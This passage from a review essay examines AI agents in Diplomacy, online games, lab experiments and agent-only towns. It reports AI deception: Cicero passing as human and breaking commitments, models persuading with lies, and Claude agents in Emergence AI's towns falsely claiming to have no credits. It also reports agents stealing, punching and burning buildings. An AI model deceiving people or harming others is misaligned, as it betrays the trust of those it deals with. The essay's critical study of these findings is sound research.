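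Cicero played 40 games against 82 people between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. An equal split among seven players would give each 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

The players do not seem to have noticed that Cicero was an AI. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but they did not know which games included an AI. No message during the games indicated that anyone believed they were playing with one, though one player voiced a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts afterwards. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that players did not remark on Cicero's occasional mistakes because negotiations lasted only five minutes and people make similar mistakes. The lack of accusations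 during the games is fairly weak evidence that nobody suspected, because Diplomacy players have good reason to keep what they know to themselves.

In the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), the team gives two reasons for not telling players that Cicero was an AI. They wanted to learn whether it could pass as human, and they expected disclosure to spoil the comparison of skill. In an earlier experiment without conversation, several players had said that they tried to identify the agent so they could attack it, although they often failed. The team told everyone about Cicero after the experiments and asked for consent to publish the conversations. For anyone planning a mixed community, the earlier players' remarks may be more useful than Cicero's score, because they show that some people wanted to attack an agent for being an agent, regardless of what it had done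 to them.

Agents can also change how people play. Meta's Diplodocus, built for Diplomacy without conversation, abandoned territory that experienced players thought vital and pushed into areas that were easier to hold. Zijlstra, who played against it in tournaments, told Dharna and colleagues that when under attack he now heads for Scandinavia or Iberia instead of putting his home centres first. He still refuses to copy its full opening as Germany, which depends on France not attacking, although he suspects it would improve his average. His account is limited evidence because he is only one player and helped develop a related system. But his new habit outlasted the games in which he learned it, and researchers who stopped recording when their agents left would miss such an effect.

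### How players treated Cicero when they knew

Cicero could have earned its score in the league by negotiating well or by moving its units well. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two. They first ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three copies could communicate and the other four could not. Communicating helped very little in these games. The most useful kind of message gained a copy only 0.2 supply centres more than random messages from old games did, and the margin of error included zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 centres.

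The researchers then ran 24 games with people recruited from Diplomacy forums. Each game had two to four human players, and Cicero filled the other places, 99 of the 168 across all games (59%). The players knew that a computer was taking part and guessed which opponents it controlled. They marked their own lies and any incoming message they thought was a lie. They also entered their planned moves before each negotiation. If a player then made an unplanned move that somebody had suggested, the researchers counted it as a successful persuasion.

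Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held so many of the places that a player no better than the humans would have won about 14. Its advantage depended on the country it played. As Austria, Cicero ended with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for people, while as Italy the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a detected broken commitment | Messages that the recipient took for a lie |
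|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% | not recorded |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% | 14.4% |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, but by the researchers' count it broke its commitments about half as often as people did with each other. That count is rough. When checked against human judgement, only 51% of the broken commitments the software flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. The figure for people dealing with each other also rests on just 35 cases. The players' suspicions were hardly more reliable. They took 162 messages from other people for lies and were right about five.

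Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more persuasive than Cicero. Their data support this but can't show how much of the gap comes from Cicero's writing and how much from distrust of machines. A player who thinks France is a bot may reject a sensible proposal that he would have accepted from a person. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to vary what players believe about a sender without changing the messages.

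People also lied to Cicero between two and three times as often as they lied to each other. They sent 273 deliberate lies to Cicero and 45 to other people, or about 5.3% and 2.0% of the messages that each kind of recipient got. Wongkamjan and colleagues give these as 3.7% and 0.6%, a sixfold gap, because they divide both counts by all the messages people sent, and people sent more than twice as many to Cicero as to each other. The researchers' explanation is that players thought Cicero would not hold a grudge. If that is right, people may exploit agents that forgive, and an agent that remembered might get better treatment, but a game that ends after three hours is a poor test of this.

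It is also unclear how well players could spot Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured this with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of bots a player found with the share of accusations that were right. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, and they infer that Cicero can no longer pass as human among people who know that such agents exist. But roughly two-thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero, so if the score is for finding Cicero rather than humans, a player who accused everybody would get about 0.8. The rise could therefore be due as much to players learning how many opponents were bots as to learning which ones were.

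Disclosure may not explain why the two trials turned out differently. People in the league didn't know about Cicero and apparently failed to notice it, while those in the later games knew about it, distrusted it and lied to it. But the later games also had ten-minute negotiations instead of five, paid volunteers, and several copies of Cicero at the same table, and any of these could have mattered.

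### Language models at the Diplomacy board

General-purpose language models can now play full Diplomacy without Cicero's special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that turns the board into text, lists the legal moves and passes messages between players. Each model tested played France in 20 games against six copies of one small model. Larger models generally did better, although the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders.

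Conversation seemed to hold back OpenAI's o3, a strong model. It outscored Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by 3.1 points in games without messages but by only 0.65 points in games with them, a lead that could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory. In another experiment, a model played Turkey and had to win over the other powers, all of which regarded it as an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. The same small model, Mistral-Small, controlled all the other powers, so this may reflect a weakness of that model and not how persuasion works in general.

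Other work replaces live people with recordings. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) gave language models situations from human games and sorted the resulting messages into eight tactics, such as apologising, complimenting and sharing information. The models used a different mix of tactics from people, and further training on human messages brought their mix closer to the human one. Like any replay simulator, this method leaves out people's reactions to the new messages.

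More recent games have mostly involved only models. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) divided Diplomacy's seven powers among two to five agents and ran each arrangement with and without negotiation. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fought over a map of ancient China, each with a persona drawn from historical texts. Neither project tested its models in live games with people, so their results don't show whether people would still distrust a current model or find it easy to spot. Cicero's weak persuasion is a finding about a 2022 system with 2.7 billion parameters, and it may not hold for today's much larger models.

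### Bots inside MMO economies

In MMOs such as Aion, Lineage and RuneScape, people run commercial bots, which are scripts that gather goods or currency for hours, often to sell for real money. These bots don't negotiate, but unlike AlphaStar and Cicero in their trials, they stay in a persistent world for a long time and may number in the thousands.

Bots' effect on prices is hard to predict. A bot that cuts wood all day adds to the supply of wood, which should lower its price, while one that earns coins from monsters adds to the supply of money, which should raise prices in general. Human woodcutters who can't compete may switch to producing other goods and lower the prices of those. A fall in the price of wood therefore doesn't prove that bots have harmed anyone, and it benefits people who buy wood.

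It is also hard to tell whether bot use spreads through friendships. Suppose Dana starts using a bot a week after her friend Emil. He may have shown her how, they may have become friends because they both dislike tedious work, or both may have reacted to the same fall in prices. Complete logs like those Pardus keeps would help, because a researcher could compare players whose friends already used bots with similar players who befriended a bot user only later. If friends do pass the habit on, adding agents to a game would also change how people choose to play.

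In 2011 Jagex, the company behind RuneScape, banned large numbers of bots from the game, an unplanned test of how an economy changes without them. Comparing prices before and after the bans would be a risky way to measure the effect. With fewer bots, the supply of wood falls, but so does the flow of new coins. Higher prices then attract people to woodcutting, so the effect in the first week may differ from the effect after six months. Some of the banned accounts may also have belonged to people who played by hand in the evenings, so the bans may have removed customers too.

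A better method is to compare the prices of goods that bots gathered with the prices of goods that they did not. In an invented example, the price of wood rises by 40% in the month after the bots are removed, while the price of a cloak that only skilled human players can win rises by 10%. If the two prices had moved together until then, the 30-point difference is a better estimate of the bots' effect on wood than the full 40%. This assumes that removing the bots did not affect cloak prices, which is doubtful if woodcutters now have more money to spend on cloaks. The best comparison would be with a second copy of the game that kept its bots.

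### Where the comparison group is missing

AlphaStar and Cicero were judged against the ratings and scores of the people they played with, but neither trial had a way to measure the agent's effect on the community. To learn whether Cicero changed how the other six players behaved, the researchers could have compared its league games with similar games among seven people to see whether alliances broke sooner or people lied to each other more. The archive of human games they used to train Cicero might have provided a rough baseline.

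The short matches also kept players from building reputations. League players could not see each other's usernames during a game, so anyone Cicero had betrayed could not recognise it by name in a later game and refuse to deal with it. That anonymity protected the experiment, but it removed much of what keeps people honest in a lasting community. In the 2024 games, some people faced Cicero more than once, and they were better at identifying it than first-timers were. Even so, each game started from a fresh board, with no debts or ruined cities carried over from the last one.

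The number of agents never varied in a way that would isolate its effect. In the 2024 games, Cicero held three to five of the seven places, but the researchers did not set out to compare these mixtures, and 24 games were too few for a good comparison. The researchers would have needed to assign groups at random to different shares of agents, including none, and keep each group together long enough for its members to learn whom to trust.

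## Small controlled groups of people and machines

Laboratory researchers can run groups with and without machines and compare the results, which the StarCraft and Diplomacy trials did not do. Their experiments are the best evidence so far of how machines affect a mixed community. But the groups are small, and people spend only minutes in them.

### Three bots in a colouring puzzle

For *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people online for 230 sessions of a colouring puzzle. Each session had a network of 20 positions, which had to be coloured green, orange or purple so that no two neighbours matched. Players could change colour at any time but saw only their own colour and their neighbours'. Groups that finished within five minutes earned a bonus of up to $3 a person, and faster groups earned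 more. Nobody could gain at another player's expense, so the only difficulty was coordination.

In 30 sessions, all 20 players were people. In another 180, three bots replaced three of the people, and the researchers did not tell the other players. The bots were simple scripts. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot took the colour least common among its neighbours, or kept its own if no other was rarer. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. The bots occupied the three positions with the most neighbours, the three with the fewest, or any three positions.

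| Position of the three bots | Never random | Random 10% of the time | Random 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most neighbours | 12 of 20 solved, 170.6 s | 17 of 20 solved, 103.1 s | 10 of 20 solved, 298.1 s |
| Anywhere | 9 of 20 solved, 300.0 s | 11 of 20 solved, 269.1 s | 10 of 20 solved, 297.3 s |
| Fewest neighbours | 10 of 20 solved, 267.2 s | 13 of 20 solved, 159.3 s | 14 of 20 solved, 70.6 s |

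Groups without bots solved the puzzle in 20 of 30 sessions, with a median time of 232.4 seconds when unsolved sessions are counted as 300 seconds. Adding slightly random bots in the best-connected positions cut the median by 55.6%, to 103.1 seconds. In seven of the nine bot arrangements, however, groups solved the puzzle less often than groups without bots did. All of those shortfalls could be due to chance.

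The randomness helped because a group can get stuck when every player makes the sensible choice. Suppose two neighbours, Frank and Greta, are both green. Each also has one orange neighbour and one purple one, so any colour they pick will clash with somebody. Neither can do better by switching alone, so both stay green. Now Frank switches to orange at random. This ends his clash with Greta but starts one with Hanna, his orange neighbour. Hanna's only other neighbour is green, so she can turn purple, and then nobody clashes. She could have done so at the start, but she had no clash of her own and could not see Frank's.

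Well-connected bots that were never random behaved like Frank before his switch. They reduced clashes but made deadlocks last longer, and the people around them experimented less too. Bots that were random 30% of the time broke up deadlocks but kept causing new clashes, and people in turn became more erratic. Bots that were random 10% of the time reduced both the number of clashes and the length of deadlocks. Speed and constant attention can't explain the benefit, because the bots that were never random were just as quick. Deadlocks also got shorter between people who had no bot for a neighbour, so the bots must have changed how people played with each other.

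The bots helped most on networks with few valid solutions. For comparison, Shirado and Christakis ran 20 sessions with three positions fixed at colours from a known solution. Those groups solved 18 of the puzzles, which was not significantly better than the groups with slightly random bots, although the bots used only their neighbours' colours.

Because nine bot arrangements were compared with people alone, one might look good by luck. If the bots had no effect, a difference as large as the best one would occur 1.5% of the time in a single comparison, but about 13% of the time in at least one of nine independent comparisons. An analysis in the supplement to *Locally noisy autonomous agents* that accounts for the difficulty of each network lowers those figures to 0.5% and about 4%. The benefit is probably real, but 55.6% is an uncertain estimate of its size. Groups with very random bots in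 the least-connected positions had an even shorter median time, 70.6 seconds, but six of those 20 groups never finished.

The more random the bots were, the less satisfied players were with their neighbours. Players preferred the bots that were never random, even though some randomness helped them. A game studio that chose between these bots by asking its players would therefore have picked less helpful ones.

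### Statements passed through a mixed network

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) has no right answer built into its task, as the colouring puzzle does, and instead uses a question that people might dispute, whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. The researchers put a written statement in each of the 25 positions of a five-by-five grid. Statements supporting the claim started in the upper half and those against it in the lower half, with a slight majority for one side, such as 14 to 11.

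Each participant took one position for one turn, read the latest statements from that position and the ones next to it, and chose the statement that this group would most likely agree with. The participant then rewrote it to reflect the group's views more accurately. The new version replaced the old one, and somebody else took the position in the next round. The human-only network ran for eight rounds of 25 turns, with 200 people taking one turn each. In the mixed network, 100 people took half the turns, and agents running on xAI's Grok-4-Fast model took the rest. The team did not tell participants whether people or AI had written what they read. The team also ran networks of agents alone 42 times, 21 with the same task and 21 with instructions to give their own opinion instead of the group's.

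Another AI model scored each statement as 1 if it supported the claim, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it opposed the claim. The team defined polarization as the variance of the scores,

P = [(z₁ − m)² + (z₂ − m)² + … + (z₂₅ − m)²] / 25,

where each z is one statement's score and m is the average. It is 0 if all the statements take the same position and about 0.99 for a 14-to-11 split. The second measure was the correlation between each statement's score and the average score of its neighbours, which is high when similar views sit side by side.

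| Network | Runs | Final polarization | Final correlation with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Half people, half agents | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Agents only, asked for the group's view | 21 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Agents only, asked for their own view | 21 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The mixed network ended with less polarization and more agreement between neighbours than either kind of pure network given the same task. Its statements also blended the styles of people and agents. People began with phrases such as "I think", agents cited the World Health Organization from the start, and the mixed network produced chatty references to studies. Gaubert and colleagues suggest that agents may bridge opposing views by writing statements that combine them. They also mention that agents may simply add useful noise, as the bots did in the colouring puzzle.

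If the result held up, it would be important, because averaging the two pure networks would not have predicted it. But the human-only and mixed networks each ran only once. The repeated agent-only runs averaged 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.49, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs. A single agent-only run could easily have ended at 0.20 or 0.45. If networks with people vary nearly as much, the three conditions may not differ at all. Gaubert and colleagues call their findings preliminary and plan more runs.

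A low polarization score can occur without a compromise. In the mixed network, the statements against the claim disappeared, leaving only supporting and neutral ones. A final grid of 18 supporting and 7 neutral statements has a polarization of 0.20, and so does one of 7 supporting and 18 neutral. The first would be a victory for one side, while the second would be closer to a compromise. The experiment also did not measure whether anyone changed their mind about red meat, since the instructions asked what a group would accept. The agents had more information than the people did, because they could see their neighbours' statements again while rewriting.

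### From a few agents to a majority

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of agents from zero to 75% to see what happens as agents become more common. Groups of 24 spent 40 rounds describing the same ambiguous figure, made from tangram pieces. In each round, members worked in new random pairs, and each wrote one English sentence about the figure without seeing their partner's. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. This score determined the human members' pay. The researchers measured consensus strength as the average similarity of the whole group's sentences in the last round, adjusted for each member's usual writing style.

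| Agent share | People | Agents | Consensus strength | Change from people alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

A few agents seemed to help the group agree, more of them hindered agreement, and a large majority of agents restored it. The group settled on a scene with a sitting rabbit when it had three agents, but on triangles, squares and the word "asymmetrical" when it had 18. The descriptions were also scored from 0 to 1 on how much they likened the figure to something in the real world, and the score fell from 0.80 to 0.05.

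Chen and colleagues' explanation is similar to the one for the ore traders who all followed one rule. The agents ran on the same model, so they described the figure in similar words from the first round, and they changed their wording less than people did. In the group with 18 agents, a person could expect to meet an agent in about 31 of the 40 rounds and would keep reading much the same sentence. People benefited from matching that sentence, so they adopted the agents' wording. In the group with three agents, a person would meet one in about five rounds, and the agents moved towards the people's wording instead, although three agents are too few to be sure of that. In the groups with intermediate numbers of agents, neither side fully adopted the other's wording.

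When agents made up a third of the group, they influenced its words more than its ideas. Chen and colleagues credit them with 60.7% of the final vocabulary. This is a moderate lead, because the formula corrects for group size and 50% would mean that agents and people contributed equally per head. The corresponding figure for ideas, worked out from the paper's other results, was only about 36%, but it was 100% in the group where agents made up 75%. The six people in that group agreed with the final description less than people in the group with three agents did, even though they had helped to settle on it.

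The paper makes these differences look far more certain than they are. For each of the five shares, the study recruited exactly enough people for one group, from 24 down to 6. The tests appear to treat the members of a group as independent, although they had been influencing each other for 40 rounds. Another group with a one-third share used a smaller version of the same model and had a consensus strength of 0.725 instead of 0.534. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's less consistent wording. But two groups with the same share might differ that much by chance, in which case the dip in the middle of the table could also be due to chance.

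When half the participants were AI agents, the experiments with red meat and tangrams had opposite results. Opinions about red meat converged more in the mixed network than among people alone, while the mixed group agreed less about the tangram than people alone did. The tasks and models were different, so both results could be right, but the general effect of a 50% agent share on agreement is still unknown. Chen and colleagues nevertheless recommend low agent shares for deliberation and intermediate ones for brainstorming, although a handful of groups is weak evidence for that advice.

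### Labelling the machines

Researchers can also keep the machine the same and change what they tell people about it. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, expected people to cooperate less in a group if one member was labeled as an AI. They had groups of three people and one bot play a ten-round game. In each round, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which the game multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among the four. If everybody contributes everything, each player ends the round with 150 tokens. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything gets 212.5, so players are tempted to let others contribute.

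The bot followed one of three rules: contribute everything, contribute nothing, or match the group's previous average. Some groups saw it labelled as a human and others as an AI. Among 236 people, average contributions were 0.4 tokens lower with the AI label, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 tokens lower to 2.95 higher, so an effect of more than 5 tokens is unlikely. The label also made no significant difference in a two-person game played afterwards. The team had registered the failed prediction in advance, but not the 5-token threshold.

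The label had little chance to affect play, though, because players saw only the group's total after each round and could not tell whether the AI or a person had held back. Even the bot's behaviour had no clear effect. People's contributions largely overlapped whether it gave everything or nothing, although the difference was worth 37.5 tokens a round to every other player. Mutzner and colleagues accept that people might treat the AI differently if they could see what it did, and limit their claim to groups with anonymous totals.

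Other experiments suggest that this limit matters. In the 2024 Diplomacy games, where each message had a visible sender, people lied to Cicero more often than to each other. After the tangram game, Chen and colleagues showed people nine of their exchanges and asked how willing they would be to adopt the partner's sentence. People were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, if they thought the partner was an AI. This reluctance appeared to reverse in the group with 18 agents, but that group included only six people.

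Shirado and Christakis also ran 20 more sessions of the colouring puzzle, with 340 new players, in which they marked each of the slightly random bots with a "B". One player tried to work mainly with the people, suspecting that the bots more or less knew what they were doing. Another kept changing colour to give the bots more room. The median time rose from 103.1 seconds to 153.4, but the difference was not statistically significant, so they conclude that the bots help just as much when people know about them. Twenty sessions per condition are too few to support that conclusion, because they can't rule out a delay of 50 seconds, which would cancel more than a third of the benefit.

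Their later work gives somewhat better support for open labelling. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) used bots to change the connections between people. Even a single bot could raise cooperation, and the method worked when people could identify the bots. A label's effect may also change as people learn what the machines are like. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found this preference among people choosing partners in small mixed societies. If people have to learn the preference, an experiment that ends after one meeting would miss it.

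### The gap between a short task and a lasting community

Kinga Makovi, who has run trust experiments with people and bots, describes her set-up in PsyPost (2023) as a "stylized society" and says it is not yet known whether people act differently towards bots in the field. The same uncertainty applies to all these experiments, because paid strangers did one task and left. This made the groups easy to compare but removed most of what holds a community together or breaks it up. Studying those missing influences is the main scientific reason to want persistent worlds.

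Nobody in the experiments owned anything for long. Mutzner and colleagues' players received 100 new tokens every round, however badly the last one had gone, so nobody could go bankrupt or corner a market. In a persistent world, an agent that trades all night might own most of a region's warehouses after a few months. Its power would then have little to do with the agent share, which measures the proportion of participants who are agents and doesn't account for wealth.

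Reputations could not form either. In the tangram game, partners were anonymous and changed every round. In the red-meat network, participants never met, because each took a single turn and then left. People could not warn others about an unhelpful partner, and a helpful agent could not become known as helpful.

To take revenge, a victim must be able to recognise the culprit and meet it again. A player in the public pot experiment who suspected the AI of paying nothing could respond only by paying in less, which would hurt the two other people as much as the AI. An EVE Online player who thinks an agent has cheated him can wait three weeks, gather friends and destroy its ships. He might go to more or less trouble to punish an agent than a human cheat, but no experiment with anonymous totals could reveal which.

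People also had no say in the rules. Shirado and Christakis list policing, sanctions and norms among the things their puzzle did not cover. Mutzner and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Makovi and others in which people cooperated less with partners they believed to be machines. Letting people punish each other did not remove the difference, but a combination of rewards and punishments did. The experimenters supplied those rewards and punishments. In a lasting community, the members would have to agree on them, pay for them, and decide whether the agents get a vote.

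These experiments also omit newcomers to an established group. Chen and colleagues argue that new members find descriptions built from triangles and squares harder to pick up than one like "a sitting rabbit". That is plausible, but nobody joined their groups after the start, so they could not test it. In the red-meat network, every participant was new, and none stayed long enough to teach the next one how things were done. A persistent world has veterans and beginners at the same time, so researchers could see whether beginners learn its customs from people or from agents.

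These omissions could reverse a result as well as change its size. In the colouring puzzle, the random bots annoyed people within five minutes, but the network was fixed and nobody could drop a neighbour. Players in a persistent world choose whom to deal with, so they might cut off the bots that were helping the group and lose the benefit.

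## Worlds populated only by AI agents

A copied world would be much easier to run without people in it, because agents don't get bored or drop out, and their memories can be erased at a reset. Researchers can learn how agents treat each other by watching agents alone. But to learn how a mixed community would behave, they would have to let some agents play the part of people, and the results could be no more accurate than those agents' imitation of people.

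### Smallville and Project Sid

In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Google put 25 agents into a small virtual town called Smallville. As Akkil, Kokku and colleagues explain in *Emergence World* (2026), each agent kept a stream of memories, scored them for importance and repeatedly reflected on them. According to Shaastra's magazine feature *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), in 48 hours the agents made friends, spent time at a pub and asked each other out when a researcher suggested a Valentine's Day party. The researchers tested whether the agents were believable as townspeople, but not whether they would do what any actual group of people would do.

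A year later, the company Altera put much larger groups into Minecraft. In *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024), each agent ran ten modules at once, including ones for memory, speech and movement. A central controller made the main decisions and passed them to the other modules. Without it, an agent might answer "Sure thing!" to a request for a pickaxe and then go exploring instead.

Altera's experiment on taxes had the best controls. Twenty-five agents were voters and taxpayers, three "influencers" argued for or against taxation, and an election manager ran the vote from a remote spot. The constitution required taxpayers to hand over 20% of their possessions. Every two minutes they received a signal and had 20 seconds to put items into a community chest. At five minutes, the taxpayers and influencers gave their opinions of the constitution. The manager turned these into amendments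 at six minutes, and the taxpayers voted on them at seven. At ten minutes, after five rounds of tax, every agent received the updated constitution, and five more rounds followed.

Taxpayers initially deposited about 20%, as the law required. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the vote lowered the rate to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. Payments rose when the influencers favoured taxes. When the team repeated the experiment with a constitution that no vote could alter, payments stayed constant. In another variant, the agents lacked the modules for social awareness, goals and checking their own actions, and payments rose whichever side the influencers took. The team ran each of the six combinations of setup and influencer position four times.

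The runs with the frozen constitution are the most informative. In those runs, influencers could change opinions but not the law, and payments stayed the same, so the agents seem to have been obeying the written rate. They did so even though the team had included no guards or police to punish an agent for keeping everything. Developers train language models to follow written instructions, and that training, rather than any social process, could explain why the agents paid. A village of people with no tax collector would probably raise less than 20%.

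Sid became known for its 1,000 agents, but runs of that size overloaded the Minecraft server and left agents unresponsive at times. The findings on culture come from a single run with 500 agents, in which 20 priests tried to spread Pastafarianism, a parody religion. The team counted any agent that said "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect convert and never removed converts from the total. Because the total could not fall, its steady growth is weak evidence that the religion spread.

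According to Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*, groups of agents fell into endless loops of polite agreement, and the developers had to add ways to break the loops. Ahn and colleagues list poor vision and spatial reasoning among the agents' main weaknesses. Agents have since become much better at the game, as *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports. Ahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their agents could not show how a society might invent democracy or money for itself, because the agents' models had learned from existing human knowledge.

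### Emergence AI's five towns

In May 2026, the New York company Emergence AI published a comparison of five towns that began with the same rules, resources and ten roles. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The towns were to run for 15 days. Each agent's energy fell constantly, and the agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Agents could earn these by pitching their achievements to their neighbours, who voted on who deserved a grant. Agents could also steal credits, punch each other and burn buildings, although the rules prohibited all three. Town hall proposals needed 70% approval to pass.

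The crime counts below come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the developer Emergence AI's own report. The other figures come from the longer paper by Akkil and colleagues.

| Model in the town | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All four | 3 | 352 | 12 |

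The Grok town died out in about four days amid violence and arson. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but neglected to keep themselves alive, and all died within a week. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. They also told the most confirmed lies, 18, typically by begging for a credit and claiming to have none when they had some, according to the town's ledger. A lie told to five neighbours counts as five, so the 18 came from only a handful of episodes.

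The results in the table could depend on luck, so they may not describe each model's character. If the choice of model made no difference and every town had an even chance of surviving, four towns would split into two survivors and two failures 37.5% of the time, which is how the four single-model towns did split. If each town had run three times, the probability that every town's three runs would all end the same way by luck would be only 1 in 256.

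Emergence AI says that it ran each set-up several times and that the broad outcome was consistent. If so, luck probably doesn't explain which towns survived. But the company has published figures for only one run of each town, without the number of repeats or the range of results, so nobody else can tell whether another Gemini town would have 600 crimes or 60. Having ten agents in each town doesn't make up for this, because the agents affect each other. Akkil told Shaastra that one crime tends to set off more. In the Grok town, one agent punched another on the first day, the victim hit back immediately, and within 90 minutes a third agent was stealing. A chance event early on could therefore change everything that happens later in a town.

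The agents' instructions also encouraged trouble. The prompt told agents that they could gain influence by punching and intimidating others, but also that violence was criminal. The "conflict mediator" was told to "manufacture productive conflict", and the description of the arson tool reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model that followed its role closely might burn down the library, while one that put the prohibitions first would not. The differences between towns may therefore reflect how each model handled contradictory instructions, and different prompts could produce a different ranking. The models were also the companies' cheaper versions, not their best.

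Emergence AI reports that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town, and suggests that safe agents can "learn" unsafe norms from their peers. But its paper records only three violations by the two Claude agents in 8,168 actions. All three were by one agent, Kade, against Flora, a Gemini agent that had burned down Kade's home twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

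In the all-Claude town, Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions. At its rate in the mixed town, the expected number would have been about 1.3, with roughly a one-in-four chance of none. The other Claude agents in that town also had clean records, but none of them had lost a home to an arsonist. Retaliation after severe provocation still matters, because an agent that passes every test among polite neighbours may behave differently among bad ones. However, Kade's retaliation is not evidence that it had adopted its neighbours' norms.

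The Grok agents changed more, with violations falling from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues interpret this as restraint learned from calmer neighbours, but Grok agents held only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, so the comparison is partly between different jobs. The published counts for the mixed town also differ. The developer's report lists 352 crimes, while the violations in the paper's table add up to 237. Both documents disclaim causal conclusions about the models, which this evidence would not support.

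### Aivilization and a simulated shooter

Aivilization, an experiment by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, came closer to including people. The Decoder's *"Aivilization" experiment lets over 22,000 AI agents model what future societies could become* describes how members of the public created agents and chose their appearance, personality and career. They could watch what the agents did and thought, chat with them, nudge them towards another job or make decisions about housing. When the experiment ended, each user would receive a "life report" on the agent's wealth, work and friendships.

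Aivilization's users directed agents from outside instead of living among them, although the team says it is simulating the coexistence of people and AI. The agents chose jobs, traded and formed social networks on their own. The Decoder gives no figures for how often users intervened. If most users created an agent and rarely came back, Aivilization was in practice a world of agents with human-designed personalities, but if they intervened every day, its prices and friendships partly reflect human choices. To estimate the effect of intervention, researchers could compare agents whose users were active with similar agents left alone, though active users might also have designed better agents.

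In *Beyond Playtesting*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) at the game studio Lightspeed tried to replace all the human players in a simulated online shooter with AI agents. In the game, players collect loot in a dangerous area and keep it only if they get out. The team taught a small language model the game's vocabulary, trained it on real players' histories to predict the next action, and then trained it to reason before choosing. A separate statistical model determined who won each battle and how much they earned. Studios want such simulations because a bad tax or price can damage a live game's economy for months.

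Unlike the builders of Sid and the five towns, this team had records from real players to compare with its agents. In the main test, the model had to predict whether a player would next fight, buy, sell or go offline. It was right 38.69% of the time, compared with 28.50% for DeepSeek-V3, a general model without the special training. A program that always answered "fight" would have beaten both, because 42.4% of the real actions were fights, but it would be useless as a simulated player. A fairer baseline is a program that picks actions at random in the right proportions. It would be correct about 33% of the time, so the trained model was better than chance by only five or six percentage points.

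The battle model did better. The team trained it on one season of the game and tested it on the next. Its predicted win rates and earnings were close to the real ones for most types of player, but less close for novices and casual players. This was a proper test on new data, but it covered the outcomes of fights, not players' decisions.

The team also simulated a change the studio had made to the real game. Players had been swapping items informally, which led to fraud, so the developer opened an official market. In the simulation, informal trading fell from 27.4% of actions to 1.5%. The team says this faithfully reproduces the effect on real players but doesn't report how far informal trading fell among them. Almost any sensible agent would move to a safer market, so predicting the direction of the change is an easy test. The mix of actions also looks doubtful. Selling made up 4.2% of simulated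 actions after the market opened, compared with 23.1% in the real histories used for the prediction test. Those histories may cover a different period or count sales differently, but a studio would need to explain such a large gap before using the simulation to set a tax.

### The Facebook experiment, run again with agents

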